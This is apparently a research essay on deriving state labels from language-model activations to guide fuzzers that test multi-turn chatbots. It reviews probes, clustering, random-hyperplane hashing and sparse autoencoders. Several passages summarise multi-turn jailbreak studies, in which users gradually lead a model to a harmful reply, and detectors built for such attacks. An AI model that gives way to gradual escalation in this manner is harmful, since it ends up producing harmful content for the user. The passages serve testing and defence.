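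The transcript and the weights fully determine the activation, so the activation can't add any information about the conversation, and in principle it doesn't lose any. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that, for almost every possible setting of a transformer's weights, two different prompts produce different activations at the last token. They also compared the last-token activations of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no match. Their algorithm recovered the text of 100 short prompts without an error from the activations at every position in one layer of GPT-2 Small.

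A fuzzer that hashed the exact activation would therefore do no better than one that hashed the text. Activations can only help if conversations that will develop in the same way have activations closer together than conversations that will develop differently. Nikolaou and colleagues found five pairs of prompts with very similar last activations and took this as a sign of overlapping meaning, but they didn't test whether the model would respond alike to both prompts in a pair.

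There is a good reason to doubt that the last activation is a useful summary. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, point out that a transformer can use attention to look up any earlier token when it needs to. Ordinary training therefore puts no pressure on the model to pack everything relevant about the past into its latest vector. They define a *belief state* as a summary b that predicts the future as well as the full history does:

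E[ f(future) | b ] = E[ f(future) | history ] for any function f of the future tokens

Training on next-token prediction alone does not guarantee that the last activation is a belief state. Teoh and colleagues add a second training goal, in which a small network learns to predict the model's next activation from the current activation and the next token. If both the token and activation predictions are perfect, the activation must be a belief state, because one can generate the rest of the sequence from it by repeatedly predicting a token and updating the activation. A fuzzer usually has to work with a target model that lacks this extra training.

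This is compatible with what Nikolaou and colleagues proved. An activation that is different for every transcript must contain everything the transcript does, but it may contain some of it in a form that is very hard to use. In the refund example, the earlier concession matters only when the customer asks for a refund, and the chatbot can look it up then. At the end of "Is there anything else I can help with?", the concession may have changed the activation so slightly that an exact comparison would detect the difference but a hash with any tolerance for noise would ignore it. The fuzzer would then merge the two conversations, as it would if it looked only at the reply.

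### When the software edits the history

The transcript a user sees can differ from the one the model receives. Reasoning models write working notes before they reply, and chat software often removes these notes from the prompt after the turn. The activation at the end of the reply is computed before the notes are removed, so it depends on them. If a model reaches the same visible reply through two different lines of reasoning, the two activations will differ. But if the software removes the notes, the next turn starts from identical prompts, so the state is the same in both cases. A fuzzer that read the activation during the original reply could easily give this one state two identifiers.

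To avoid this, the fuzzer can rebuild the history as the next turn will receive it, rerun the model on it and read the activation then. If the software keeps the notes, as it may while an agent is partway through a series of tool calls, they are part of the state and should stay in the rebuilt history.

*Context compaction* changes the history more drastically. When a conversation approaches the limit of the context window, the software replaces the older turns with a summary, which a model usually writes. Two conversations with the same summary and the same recent turns are then in the same state, whatever their users said before. The summary may leave out the chatbot's concession about delivery dates, or state it more firmly than the chatbot did ("customer is eligible for a refund"). Because the model samples the summary, one transcript can lead to several states. A fuzzer should therefore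 treat compaction as a separate transition and store the compacted prompt with the seed. An agent also has state in files and accounts that may not appear in any prompt.

### Belief states in the residual stream

Researchers usually look for information in activations by training a *probe*, a small classifier or regression that predicts some property of the text from the activation. A successful probe shows that the activation and the property are correlated. If changing the activation changes the output, that is stronger evidence, because it shows that the model uses the information. Identifying states from activations has a different requirement. If two conversations have similar activations, the model must respond similarly when both receive the same later messages.

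The cleanest evidence comes from artificial data. A *hidden Markov model* is a process that moves between a few hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. An observer who sees only the symbols can work out how likely each hidden state is, and this list of probabilities is the observer's belief state. If η is the current belief, written as a row of probabilities, and the next symbol is x, the new belief is

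η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ **1**)

Here T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table that gives, for each pair of hidden states, the probability of emitting x while moving from the first to the second. **1** is a column of ones, used to make the new probabilities add up to 1.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) explains this with a process that endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit. If an observer joins at an unknown point and sees 01, the random digit must come next, so 0 and 1 are equally likely. An observer who sees 10 instead can't tell whether the 0 was the random digit or the start of a new cycle, so the next digit is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. This is a simple version of the problem of the two bland replies, since both observers make the same prediction for the next digit but differ about the one after it. That later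 digit is certain to be 0 for the observer who saw 01, but has only a one-in-four chance of being 0 for the observer who saw 10.

Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on processes of this kind and used linear regression to predict the correct belief state from the residual stream. For a process called Mess3, the possible beliefs form a fractal when plotted, and the regression recovered that fractal from the final layer. When they shuffled the beliefs so that the beliefs no longer matched the inputs, the regression failed to recover it.

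Another process, RRXOR, has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-symbol prediction. Shai and colleagues found that a transformer represents these states differently even when predicting the next symbol doesn't require it. Distances in the transformer's representation closely matched distances between the belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), but differences in next-symbol predictions explained the representation distances poorly (R² = 0.31). This pattern appeared only when they combined the activations from all layers. The final layer had lost some of the distinctions, presumably because it is used to choose the next symbol, so a fuzzer that reads only that layer could miss them.

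In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) extended the work to six open language models with up to nine billion parameters. They gave the models sequences of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models. They designed most of these processes for the study, so the language models are unlikely to have seen them in training. Linear probes recovered the belief states with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the language model and the process.

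They also tested whether the models use this information. They changed the activations at the last ten positions to represent a different belief, and the models' predictions moved towards those that the new belief implied. Inserting a random belief had no such effect. This is causal evidence, but mainly about the next token, because the next-token probabilities can be calculated directly from the belief. Balcells and colleagues also shifted the activations in ways that changed the belief without changing the next-token prediction, and detected the shift in later layers. A fuzzer depends on such a shift affecting later tokens, and whether it did remains unresolved.

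The models' predictions kept improving over the first 5,000 to 10,000 tokens of context, and the main probes used only positions after 15,000. Conversations in a fuzzing campaign will usually be much shorter, though they will be in a language the model already knows.

There is less evidence from ordinary text. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) trained a model on natural-looking documents influenced by a hidden variable with eight values. A regression could read the belief about that variable from the residual stream, although the model's version was noisier than an ideal observer's. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) presents a method for finding similar structures in pretrained models without knowing the hidden states in advance. But nobody has the correct labels for the hidden variables of natural text, so it is hard to confirm that the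 structures it finds are belief states.

A fuzzer would have the same difficulty. In the artificial studies, the regression was trained on the correct beliefs, so it could find the few relevant directions among dozens or thousands. Without those labels, a fuzzer that compares whole activations may mostly measure differences in topic or wording.

### Two routes to the same corner

Vafa and colleagues tested behavioural equivalence directly, in systems where they knew the true states. They counted a continuation as accepted if the model gave each of its tokens a probability above 1%. For their *compression* metric, they took pairs of histories that lead to the same true state and checked whether the model accepted the same continuations after both. The score is the average share of pairs that pass.

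The *distinction* metric compares two histories that lead to different states, using the shortest continuations that are valid after the first history but not the second. Recall is the share of these continuations that the model also accepts after the first and rejects after the second. Precision is the share of continuations the model distinguishes in this way that are in fact valid only after the first.

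They trained transformers to predict turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, where the true state is the current intersection and the destination. The training routes were shortest paths, shortest paths after random changes to the street lengths, or random walks.

| Training routes | Valid next turns | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall |
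|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with varied street lengths | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

All three transformers look excellent on the usual tests (the first two columns of results). But the one trained on shortest routes passed the compression test for only a tenth of pairs, and this weakness affected the routes it produced. Without detours, 99% of its routes were valid. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 1% of its turns with other legal ones, that fell to 69%, and to 8% when they replaced 10%. The transformer trained on random routes had no trouble with detours at the 10% rate.

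The last row of the table matters most for a state identifier. A probe could read the correct intersection from this transformer's activations 99% of the time, but in about half the cases the transformer accepted different continuations after two routes to the same intersection. Even a nearly perfect probe therefore doesn't show that the model behaves the same way after all histories with the same label.

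For a mapmaker, this is a defect in the transformer, but a fuzzer tests the model as it behaves. If the model responds differently after two routes to the same corner, the fuzzer should treat them as two states, even though they end at the same point on the map. The difference may even be a bug the fuzzer is meant to find. Identifying states by the categories a person considers important, such as the current intersection or whether a refund is due, would merge the two.

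Vafa and colleagues also gave eight language models puzzles about how three people are seated. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues fully determined the seating, but it scored only 0.21 for compression and 0.56 for distinction recall. Compression scores across the eight models ranged from 0.08 to 0.53. These models are old, and newer ones may be more consistent, but the method doesn't depend on the model. The method could also grade a state identifier. The tester would check that the model responds alike to the same follow-ups in conversations with the same identifier, and that at least one follow-up gets different responses in conversations with different identifiers.

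### What changes during a conversation

An identifier could use a *direction* for each property of interest, meaning a fixed way of combining the numbers in an activation into a single score. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a serious problem with this approach in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They used yes/no questions with known answers to fit a direction for factuality in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They then added questions at different points in a conversation and used the direction to score the activation at the word "Yes" or "No".

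In a conversation about whether the model was conscious, and in another where it played a spiritual guide, the scores for general science questions stayed roughly the same, but the scores for questions about the conversation's topic reversed, so that false answers scored as more factual than true ones. They reversed even though Lampinen and colleagues had fitted the direction to withstand a prompt telling the model to give the opposite answer to every question. The activations do record something about the conversation, but the same score can mean different things at different turns, so a fuzzer that relied on it could give two different situations the same label.

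The scores also reversed when Lampinen and colleagues replayed a script instead of having the model write its side of the conversation, which is convenient for a fuzzer that edits the model's turns. Their procedure also suggests a way around the problem of bland replies. A fuzzer could add a fixed question, such as "Can I return my jacket?", to a copy of the conversation and read the activation there, where the answer depends on earlier concessions. They didn't test the procedure for this purpose.

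Three studies examine attacks that develop over several turns. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) analysed five conversations in which a user had gradually led a model to a harmful reply. They ran the conversations on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and on a version with extra training to resist attacks. They kept the text of the final reply the same and varied how many of the earlier turns came before it. A classifier then labelled the activation at each token of the reply as harmful or benign. In most cases, it labelled fewer tokens harmful when more of the earlier turns were included, and the sharpest drop usually came with the first added turn.

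Since the reply was identical each time, the history must have caused the change in the activations, which is almost guaranteed by how attention works. It is much less clear whether the change reflects the model's willingness to comply. The classifier was at least 99.7% accurate on single-turn examples, but it was trained only on those, so it may have been responding to the longer context. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how far the classifier captures the model's own notion of harm. Because all five attacks succeeded, they also couldn't check whether the activations differ when an attack fails.

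*State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that conversations have states in the behavioural sense. The researchers kept the final request unchanged and altered the history before it. The model complied less often when they shuffled the earlier turns, removed some of them or inserted a refusal. Because shuffling had an effect, a list of the topics covered so far would not be enough to identify the state.

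Li and colleagues' evidence about activations is weaker. It comes from one 8-billion-parameter model and is correlational, since they changed only the text, not the activations. They measured activations along a direction that earlier research had linked to refusals. The score was 2.35 for the harmful request on its own, 0.13 after the first turn of the attack, 0.08 after the second and about −0.01 after the third. Almost the entire drop came at the first turn, so the score separated the direct request from the attack but barely separated the attack's turns from one another. Li and colleagues also note that harmless technical discussions and creative writing score low on the same direction. Using the score as a state label would therefore group an innocent conversation about fiction with an attack that is about to succeed.

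Kulkarni (2026), in *Latent Adversarial Detection*, comes closest to a working tool. The detector reads the activation at the last token of each user turn and estimates whether the conversation is an attack. On 797 synthetic conversations with Gemma 3 27B, it caught 76.2% of attacks when it used only the current activation. Kulkarni then added five numbers that describe how the activation had moved since the start, and detection rose to 93.8%, with false alarms on 3.5% of harmless conversations. The most useful of the five included the total distance travelled,

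C = ‖v₂ − v₁‖ + ‖v₃ − v₂‖ + … + ‖vₜ − vₜ₋₁‖

where vₜ is the activation at turn t.

The results on real conversations were much worse. A detector trained only on synthetic data raised false alarms on 99.1% of harmless chats from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. After Kulkarni added real chats to the training data, false alarms across all sources fell to between 2% and 4%, but the detectors caught only 47% to 71% of the attacks in real chats. In a more detailed breakdown for four models, the range was 52% to 58%. Detectors for one model also worked poorly on others, so a fuzzer would probably need to calibrate its identifier separately for each target.

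Kulkarni's comparison with text gives some evidence that activations are a more useful summary than the transcript. A classifier based on word frequencies caught 95.1% of attacks in the combined test set but flagged 58.6% of harmless conversations. The activation detectors caught 85% to 89% of attacks and flagged 2% to 4% of harmless conversations. However, word frequencies are a weak baseline, and a fairer one would be a good text-embedding model, which turns a passage into a vector that reflects its meaning.

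Even a perfect detector of this kind wouldn't necessarily identify states. Its labels describe what the user is trying to do, and a model may be equally likely to refuse whether or not the user has bad intentions. The distance travelled doesn't necessarily identify states either, because it depends on the route the conversation took. If one customer gets a concession in two messages and another goes through six topics first, the chatbot may treat their next request the same way, even though the second conversation covered far more distance.

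## Turning activations into a state identifier

Two different conversations almost never produce exactly the same activation, so a fuzzer needs a short label that is the same for conversations that will develop alike and different for those that won't. The tester has to decide which model, layer and token to read activations from before picking a formula for the label.

### Who can read the activations

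A fuzzer that reads activations needs the model's weights, just as StateAFL needs the server's source code. Developers can therefore use the method on their own models, and anyone can use it on open-weight models, whose weights are free to download. Customers who use a model over the internet normally receive only its text. Developers may already have much of the software. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes proposals for misuse detectors that need little computation because they reuse activations the model has already computed, instead of having a second language model read the output.

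A tester without the weights could run a second, open model on the same transcript and use its activations. *Grounding Probes* (2026) detected hallucinations this way, with an AUC of 0.88 to 0.89. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random bad case above a random good one, so guessing gives 0.5. Unlike the presence of a hallucination, which is the same whichever model processes the reply, a state depends on how the model under test will react. If the shop has trained its chatbot to keep refusing a refund when a customer mentions a late parcel, the activations of a second model without that training may still indicate progress towards a refund.

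Nobody seems to have tested whether an observer can stand in for the target in a fuzzer. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) has a suitable design for such a test. It compares an observer that shares the target's weights against larger models trained the same way to describe the target, and against a more capable model that only reads the transcript.

Another option is to assign states from the visible text. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) uses a text-embedding model to convert each step of an agent's run into a vector and groups similar vectors into states. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) builds a state machine from recorded agent runs, and on one benchmark a single machine fitted the runs of four different models perfectly. This suggests that the machine mostly describes the tools and tasks, which the models shared.

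*Taxi* (2026) gives an idea of how much such labels leave out. It sorts the steps of four agents into 29 behaviours, such as reading code or recovering from an error. Knowing the current behaviour reduced the uncertainty about the next one from about 4.2 bits to 3.3, roughly equivalent to going from 18 equally likely options to ten. Knowing the previous behaviour as well removed at most another 0.02 bits. If the earlier part of a run affects what the agent does next, these labels capture little of that effect. Activations might capture more, but a fuzzer that uses them should have to outperform one that uses text labels, which take fewer resources to produce and work on any model.

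### Which layer and which token

The final layer is a poor default. In *Grounding Probes*, reading it instead of the chosen layer lowered the AUC by 0.05 to 0.08, and Shai and colleagues found that the final layer had lost some distinctions between belief states. Early layers mostly process individual words, so a middle layer is a reasonable start. The tester can compare a few before the campaign.

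The choice of token matters more. In *Lost with a Map*, Dokme and Heck (2026) trained linear probes on the activations of eight language models at the last token before the model acts, using conversations in which users look for things like hotels and restaurants. The probes identified which subject was under discussion (F1 scores of 0.93 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect) and, less reliably, which kinds of detail the user had specified (0.75 to 0.81). But three turns after a user had given a specific value, such as a price range, the probes identified it from the last token in only 18% to 31% of cases, compared with 96% to 99% from the tokens where the user had stated it.

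The models still used those earlier tokens. When Dokme and Heck stopped later positions from attending to the place where the user had stated a value, the share of correct values fell from 47–61% to 20–24%, but the probes' readings of which details were active stayed the same about 98% of the time. A fuzzer that relied on similar information could detect that a customer had given a delivery date but not which date, so it could assign the same state to conversations about a parcel that arrived last week and one that arrived two months ago.

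Corrections cause a similar problem. In pairs of conversations that differed only in which of two values was current, the probes identified the current value 51% to 59% of the time, barely better than guessing. Some of the larger models chose correctly in most cases where the probe was wrong.

These results support the earlier suggestion of adding a fixed question to a copy of the conversation. When Dokme and Heck added text that named the detail they wanted, the probes recovered its value at that point in 62% to 94% of cases. Names and times remained hard to recover, so the method may not work well for a delivery date.

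The fuzzer can also average the activations over several tokens. Averaging over the whole response beat reading a single position in all 28 combinations of layer and observer that *Grounding Probes* tested. For a state label, though, an average over the reply mainly describes the reply, which may be the same sentence in two different states. An average over the whole conversation changes too slowly, because after 2,000 tokens a new 50-token message makes up only about 2% of it. Averaging over the tokens of a fixed question avoids both problems, since the words are the same every time and any difference in the average must come from the history. I know of no test of this proposal.

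### Centring and scaling

Activations from one layer often point in roughly the same direction because they share a large common part. Suppose two activations share a part of length 10, and each also has a part of length 1 that is unrelated to the other's. The angle between them is only about 8 degrees. Once the fuzzer subtracts the common part, the angle is 90 degrees. The usual correction is

v = (a − μ) / σ

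where a is the activation, μ is the average activation over a sample of conversations, and σ is the standard deviation of each number in that sample. Dividing by σ prevents a few very large numbers from dominating every comparison, but it also magnifies numbers that hardly vary and may be mostly noise. The tester should calculate μ and σ at the same layer and position that the fuzzer will read, and then leave them alone. If they change during a campaign, old and new labels no longer mean the same thing.

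### Grids, and a fuzzer for speech recognition

The oldest of these methods comes from work on *recurrent networks*, which process a sequence one step at a time and carry a hidden state forward:

(next state, output) = f(current state, input)

A recurrent network's hidden state contains all the information it retains about earlier inputs. If two input sequences lead to the same hidden state, the network will respond identically to the same later inputs, much as a server would with identical memory. A transformer's last activation doesn't guarantee this in practice, because the model also reads its key-value cache.

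Du, Xie and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Cruiser*, built a fuzzer around this idea and tested it on DeepSpeech, Mozilla's speech recogniser, whose hidden state has 2,048 numbers. They first applied *principal component analysis* (PCA), which finds the directions in which a sample varies most, and kept the top three. They then divided each direction into m equal intervals. If z is the position along one direction, and low and high are the smallest and largest values in the sample, the interval is

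⌊ m × (z − low) / (high − low) ⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. The three interval numbers together are the label. This costs about 6,000 multiplications per hidden state, which is next to nothing.

DeepCruiser's loop is essentially AFL's. It takes a recording from the queue and changes its volume, speed or pitch, or adds noise, within limits meant to keep it sounding the same to a person. If the transcript's error rate passes a threshold, the changed recording counts as a failure. Otherwise, DeepCruiser keeps it if it increases coverage, which is the share of the states seen in training that the tests have also reached. DeepCruiser already combined coverage-guided fuzzing with states inferred from a network's internals, but it tested single recordings rather than exchanges in which the system's replies affect the next input.

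| Intervals per direction | Cells in the grid | Cells reached by training audio | Coverage of 100 seeds | Coverage after 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 553 | 26.1% | 43.2% |
| 20 | 8,000 | 3,291 | 20.1% | 40.5% |
| 50 | 125,000 | 40,589 | 12.3% | 36.2% |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 263,106 | 5.5% | 28.4% |

Du and colleagues prefer the finer grids. They made 10,000 altered copies of 100 recordings and compared the states each copy visited with those its original visited. They measured the overlap with the *Jaccard index*, the number of shared states divided by the number that either one visited. On the coarsest grid, more than 90% of copies scored at least 0.3, while on the finest, more than 85% scored below 0.1. They take the low scores as a sign of precision, because the finest grid can distinguish very similar inputs. But the copies were supposed to sound the same as the originals,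 so many of these distinctions could be false splits for a fuzzer.

The evidence about defects is also weaker than it looks. Copies with more transcription errors tended to share fewer states with their originals, which Du and colleagues describe as a strong correlation, but heavier distortion could easily cause both. They also found higher average error rates with finer grids. However, they didn't run DeepCruiser without coverage guidance, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the states helped.

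Grids typically make two kinds of error. They can split a state by giving different labels to two almost identical vectors on either side of a boundary. They can also merge different states, because PCA drops any direction in which the sample varies little, even if that direction determines what the model does next. In a chatbot, the directions with the most variation may well reflect topic or language, so a grid could give the same label to a chatbot that is about to grant a refund and one that isn't.

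### Clusters

Clustering places the boundaries according to the data. *K-means*, the most common method, finds K central points, called centroids, and gives each vector the label of the nearest one:

label(v) = the i that minimises ‖v − cᵢ‖

Here cᵢ is the i-th centroid. The tester fits the centroids on a sample beforehand, and each new label then needs K distance calculations.

In *DeepCover*, Golshanrad and Faghih (2024) compared K-means with the grid method of DeepStellar, a later system by Du and colleagues. They used small recurrent networks that recognised handwritten digits or spoken commands. Each recurrent layer's state had 64 numbers. Their main measure, *purity*, is the share of inputs whose predicted class is the most common one among the inputs that end in the same state, so low purity is a sign of false merges.

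For one of the digit networks, the grid produced 655 states with 76% purity, and K-means produced 25 states with 93% purity. Purity alone isn't enough, because a state with one input is always pure. For a similar speech network, the grid had 99% purity but produced 187,660 states, and the states where at least one input ended held an average of only 1.4 inputs each.

Some of K-means' advantage may come from the directions chosen before clustering, which can matter as much as how they are divided up. When Golshanrad and Faghih kept the grid but replaced PCA with a method that chooses directions to separate the predicted classes, purity on the three digit networks rose from 76% to 90%, from 49% to 81% and from 19% to 78%.

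They also used the states to predict when a network would make a mistake. The AUC was 0.87 to 0.93 with K-means states and 0.79 to 0.87 with the grid. The most useful feature, which accounted for 78% of the predictor's information, was the share of training inputs ending in the same state that had received the same prediction. New transitions accounted for 5%, and the number of new states, which coverage-guided fuzzing uses as a sign of possible trouble, accounted for only about 1%. In these networks, an unusual prediction in a familiar state was a much better sign of a mistake than an unfamiliar state.

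K-means assigns every vector to a cluster, even if the vector is unlike anything in the sample. DeepCover therefore sets a maximum distance for clusters at the edge of the sample, and a vector beyond that distance starts a new state, much as in StateAFL. A fuzzer needs a rule like this to discover states missing from the sample.

Clusters in a language model may be much less distinct. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) grouped activations from the reasoning of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. It averaged the layer 15 activations over each sentence, used PCA to reduce each average from 2,880 dimensions to 100, and scaled every vector to the same length. K-means, which assigns every point to a group, sorted the sentences into 12 groups. HDBSCAN, which finds dense regions and can leave points out, labeled 77% of the sentences as noise. Most of the K-means boundaries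 may therefore run through continuous data, where a small change in wording can change the label.

### What happened when researchers tried this on language models

*LUNA* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2023) applies grids and clusters to three open language models with seven to 13 billion parameters. It reads the hidden state at each generated token, reduces it with PCA and assigns it to a state. It then counts how often each state follows another and uses the counts to build a *Markov chain*, a state machine with a probability on every transition. The paper also tests a more elaborate model with an extra layer of hidden states, but the best five settings on every task use the simple chain.

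LUNA uses its chain to detect abnormal behaviour. To detect false answers, it scores each state based on how often the training answers that passed through it were true, then averages the scores of the states that a new answer passes through. To detect prompts altered to mislead the model or rewritten in an unusual style, it uses the transition probabilities instead, assuming that abnormal inputs lead to rare transitions.

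Song and colleagues tested 180 combinations of settings. Depending on the task and model, between 20% and 64% of them gave significantly different transition probabilities for normal and abnormal cases. Among those, the average AUC was only 0.55 to 0.70. The best settings reached 0.65 to 0.90, with the top score on a programming benchmark. These scores are higher than a tester could expect on a new task, because they come from picking the best combinations after the fact.

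LUNA's trade-offs are still useful for a fuzzer. Keeping more PCA directions generally made the chain fit the data better, but small changes to the hidden state then changed the label more often. Grids also created huge numbers of empty states. On one model, four of the five best settings for detecting misleading prompts had at least ten billion cells, for a dataset of fewer than 12,000 examples. This can work for a detector, which can treat a transition that never occurred in training as a warning. But a fuzzer using such a grid would treat nearly every conversation as new and add it to the queue.

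LUNA's tasks were also single prompts, such as a question or a programming problem. Its states track the model token by token within one answer, and the experiments didn't test whether these states can track a conversation over several turns.

### Random hyperplanes

StateAFL's TLSH works on bytes, but *random-hyperplane hashing*, also called SimHash, does a similar job for vectors. The fuzzer draws b random directions r₁, …, r_b once and keeps them for the whole campaign. Bit i of the code is

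bitᵢ = 1 if rᵢ · v ≥ 0, otherwise 0

so each bit records which side of a random flat boundary the vector lies on. *Leveraging Binary Hashing for Scalable Index Assignment in Semantic Communications* (2026) uses the same formula and subtracts the mean first. Without that step, nearly all the activations could fall on the same side of most boundaries.

If θ is the angle between two vectors, they agree on any one bit with probability

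P(same bit) = 1 − θ/π

with θ in radians, or 1 − θ/180 in degrees. To see why, picture the flat plane that contains both vectors. A random boundary crosses that plane as a line at a random angle, and it separates the vectors only if it falls in the gap between them. Since the bits are independent, the number of bits that differ follows a binomial distribution, as *Hippocampus* (2026) explains.

Take two activations 5 degrees apart. Each bit agrees with probability 175/180, so all 32 bits of a short code agree with probability (175/180)³², or about 41%. More than half of such pairs would get different labels if the fuzzer required an exact match. Vectors 30 degrees apart differ in 32 × 30/180, or about 5.3 bits on average. If the fuzzer accepts up to three differing bits, it matches about 99% of the 5-degree pairs, but also about 20% of the 30-degree pairs. Longer codes separate the two cases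 better:

| Angle | 32 bits, exact match | 32 bits, up to 3 differ | 128 bits, exact match | 128 bits, up to 10 differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 41% | 99% | 2.7% | 99.9% |
| 15° | 6% | 72% | under 0.01% | 50% |
| 30° | 0.3% | 20% | under 0.01% | 0.3% |

More bits help only if the fuzzer can match two codes despite some differing bits. If it requires an exact match, a longer code causes more false splits. Even with 128 bits, the result depends largely on chance over a wide range of angles, as the 15-degree row shows.

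*Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models* (2026) hashes the content of generated media and allows a bit to differ only if the vector lies close to that bit's boundary. A fuzzer could do the same by saving the vector's distance from each bit's boundary along with the code. It would then treat two codes as different states if they differed in a bit whose boundary was far from the vector, even if few bits differed overall.

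Hashing takes little compute. A 128-bit code for an activation of 4,096 numbers takes about 524,000 multiplications, while a model with eight billion parameters needs roughly eight billion to process one token. Hashing also needs no training data apart from the sample for centring. *#Exploration* (2016) used these codes to guide a search in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error. It counted how often the program had visited each code, to encourage it to explore unfamiliar situations. The number of bits controlled how finely the codes divided situations.

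Random hyperplanes treat every direction alike, which is their weakness. Suppose a concession about delivery dates moves the activation sideways by 5% of its length, an angle of about 3 degrees. A 128-bit code with a threshold of 10 would almost always ignore that change. If rewording an earlier message moves the activation by 20 degrees, the same code will usually split conversations that should match. No threshold handles both cases correctly, because one high enough to accept the rewording would also accept the concession.

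### A few chosen directions

One way round this is to measure only what the tester cares about. The fuzzer takes directions d₁, …, dₖ for properties such as refusal or agreement with the customer, calculates a score for each one, and divides the scores into ranges:

scoreᵢ = dᵢ · v

Two directions with three ranges each give at most nine readable labels, such as "refusal low, agreement high". The calculation takes almost no compute, but someone has to collect labelled examples to find the directions.

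The label merges states that differ only in something the tester left out. A direction may also measure the wrong thing. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) describes earlier probes for strategic deception that had AUCs of 0.96 or more but sometimes reacted to text about deception when the model did not intend to deceive. Lampinen and colleagues found that a factuality direction can reverse during a conversation.

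A compromise is to learn several dozen directions from labelled conversations, project the activations onto them, and cluster or hash the projections. Dokme and Heck found that 32 directions chosen with labels recovered the structure of a conversation better than 32 PCA directions for every model and task they tried. For a fuzzer, the most relevant labels would be the model's later behaviour. The tester could ask the same follow-up questions after each of a few hundred conversations and look for directions that predict the answers. This would bring the identifier closer to the behavioural definition of a state, but it would require many extra runs before the campaign begins.

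### Sets of active features

A *sparse autoencoder* looks for meaningful directions without labels. It is a small network, which researchers train on a language model's activations, that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. These items are called *features*. In the simplest version, with x as the activation, f as the list of feature strengths and W as the matrix of feature directions, training looks for a small value of

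‖x − W f‖² + λ × (sum of the strengths in f)

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalises feature strength, so most features stay at zero. Some features have a recognisable subject, such as computer code or arithmetic.

A tester could label each state with the set of autoencoder features above some strength, and measure how similar two sets are with the Jaccard index. Unlike a random hash, this label would show what had changed when a conversation entered a new state. But the tester needs an autoencoder for the right model and layer, and those exist for only some open models. With a dictionary of 16,384 features and activations of 4,096 numbers, finding the active features takes about 67 million multiplications, which is little computation compared with running the model.

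Features may depend too heavily on particular words. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, took the 100 features that best distinguished reasoning from other text in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. They inserted a few of the words most associated with each feature into text without any reasoning, which raised the activity of 45% to 90% of the features. In their main experiments, they used another language model to search for counterexamples to 248 of the remaining features. The search found unrelated text that activated the features and paraphrases of real reasoning that didn't, and none of the 248 features reliably tracked reasoning.

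A label made from such features would change when a user rewords a message, and might stay the same when the situation changes but the wording is similar. This result may not apply to every feature, since Ma and colleagues looked only for reasoning features and judged each one separately. They also found that features in one model's middle layers were less tied to specific words than those in its early or late layers.

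None of these studies used its labels to guide a fuzzer through a conversation, so any choice between the methods is partly a guess. I would start with a 128-bit hash of a centred middle-layer activation, read after a fixed question, and create a new state when the nearest stored code differs by more than 10 bits. This hash takes little compute and can label situations that weren't in the sample. The fuzzer should also save the activation itself, which takes about 8 kilobytes at two bytes per number. If the labels work poorly, the tester can try other directions or thresholds without running the conversations again.

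## Calibrating the identifier against noise and rewording

A threshold of 10 differing bits is only a starting guess. To set it properly, a tester has to measure how far activations move both when the state stays the same and when it changes.

Two conversations that look alike can have different activations for three reasons. The hardware may round differently, even if every token is the same. The model may sample a different reply to the same user messages. Or the user may word a message differently. An identifier should ignore rounding differences and any rewording that leaves the chatbot's later behaviour unchanged. But a different reply can change the state. If the shop's chatbot agrees to count the 30 days from delivery in one run and declines in another, the fuzzer should record two states.

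If a chatbot samples its replies, a tester can't follow StateAFL in treating every difference between repeated runs of a seed as noise. Real changes of state would also count as noise, and the threshold would end up too high.

### Rounding errors

Computers store a model's numbers to only a few significant digits, so adding them in a different order can change the result. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He, gives an extreme example in which adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 0.1.

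When the same request produces slightly different activations from run to run, the cause is usually the *batch*, the group of requests that a server processes together. The software splits up its sums differently for different batch sizes, so a request's activations depend slightly on how busy the server is. Many people blame the chip's parallel cores, which may finish in a different order each time. Horace He shows that this is mostly wrong for language models, since the same matrix multiplication on the same data gives exactly the same result 1,000 times in a row.

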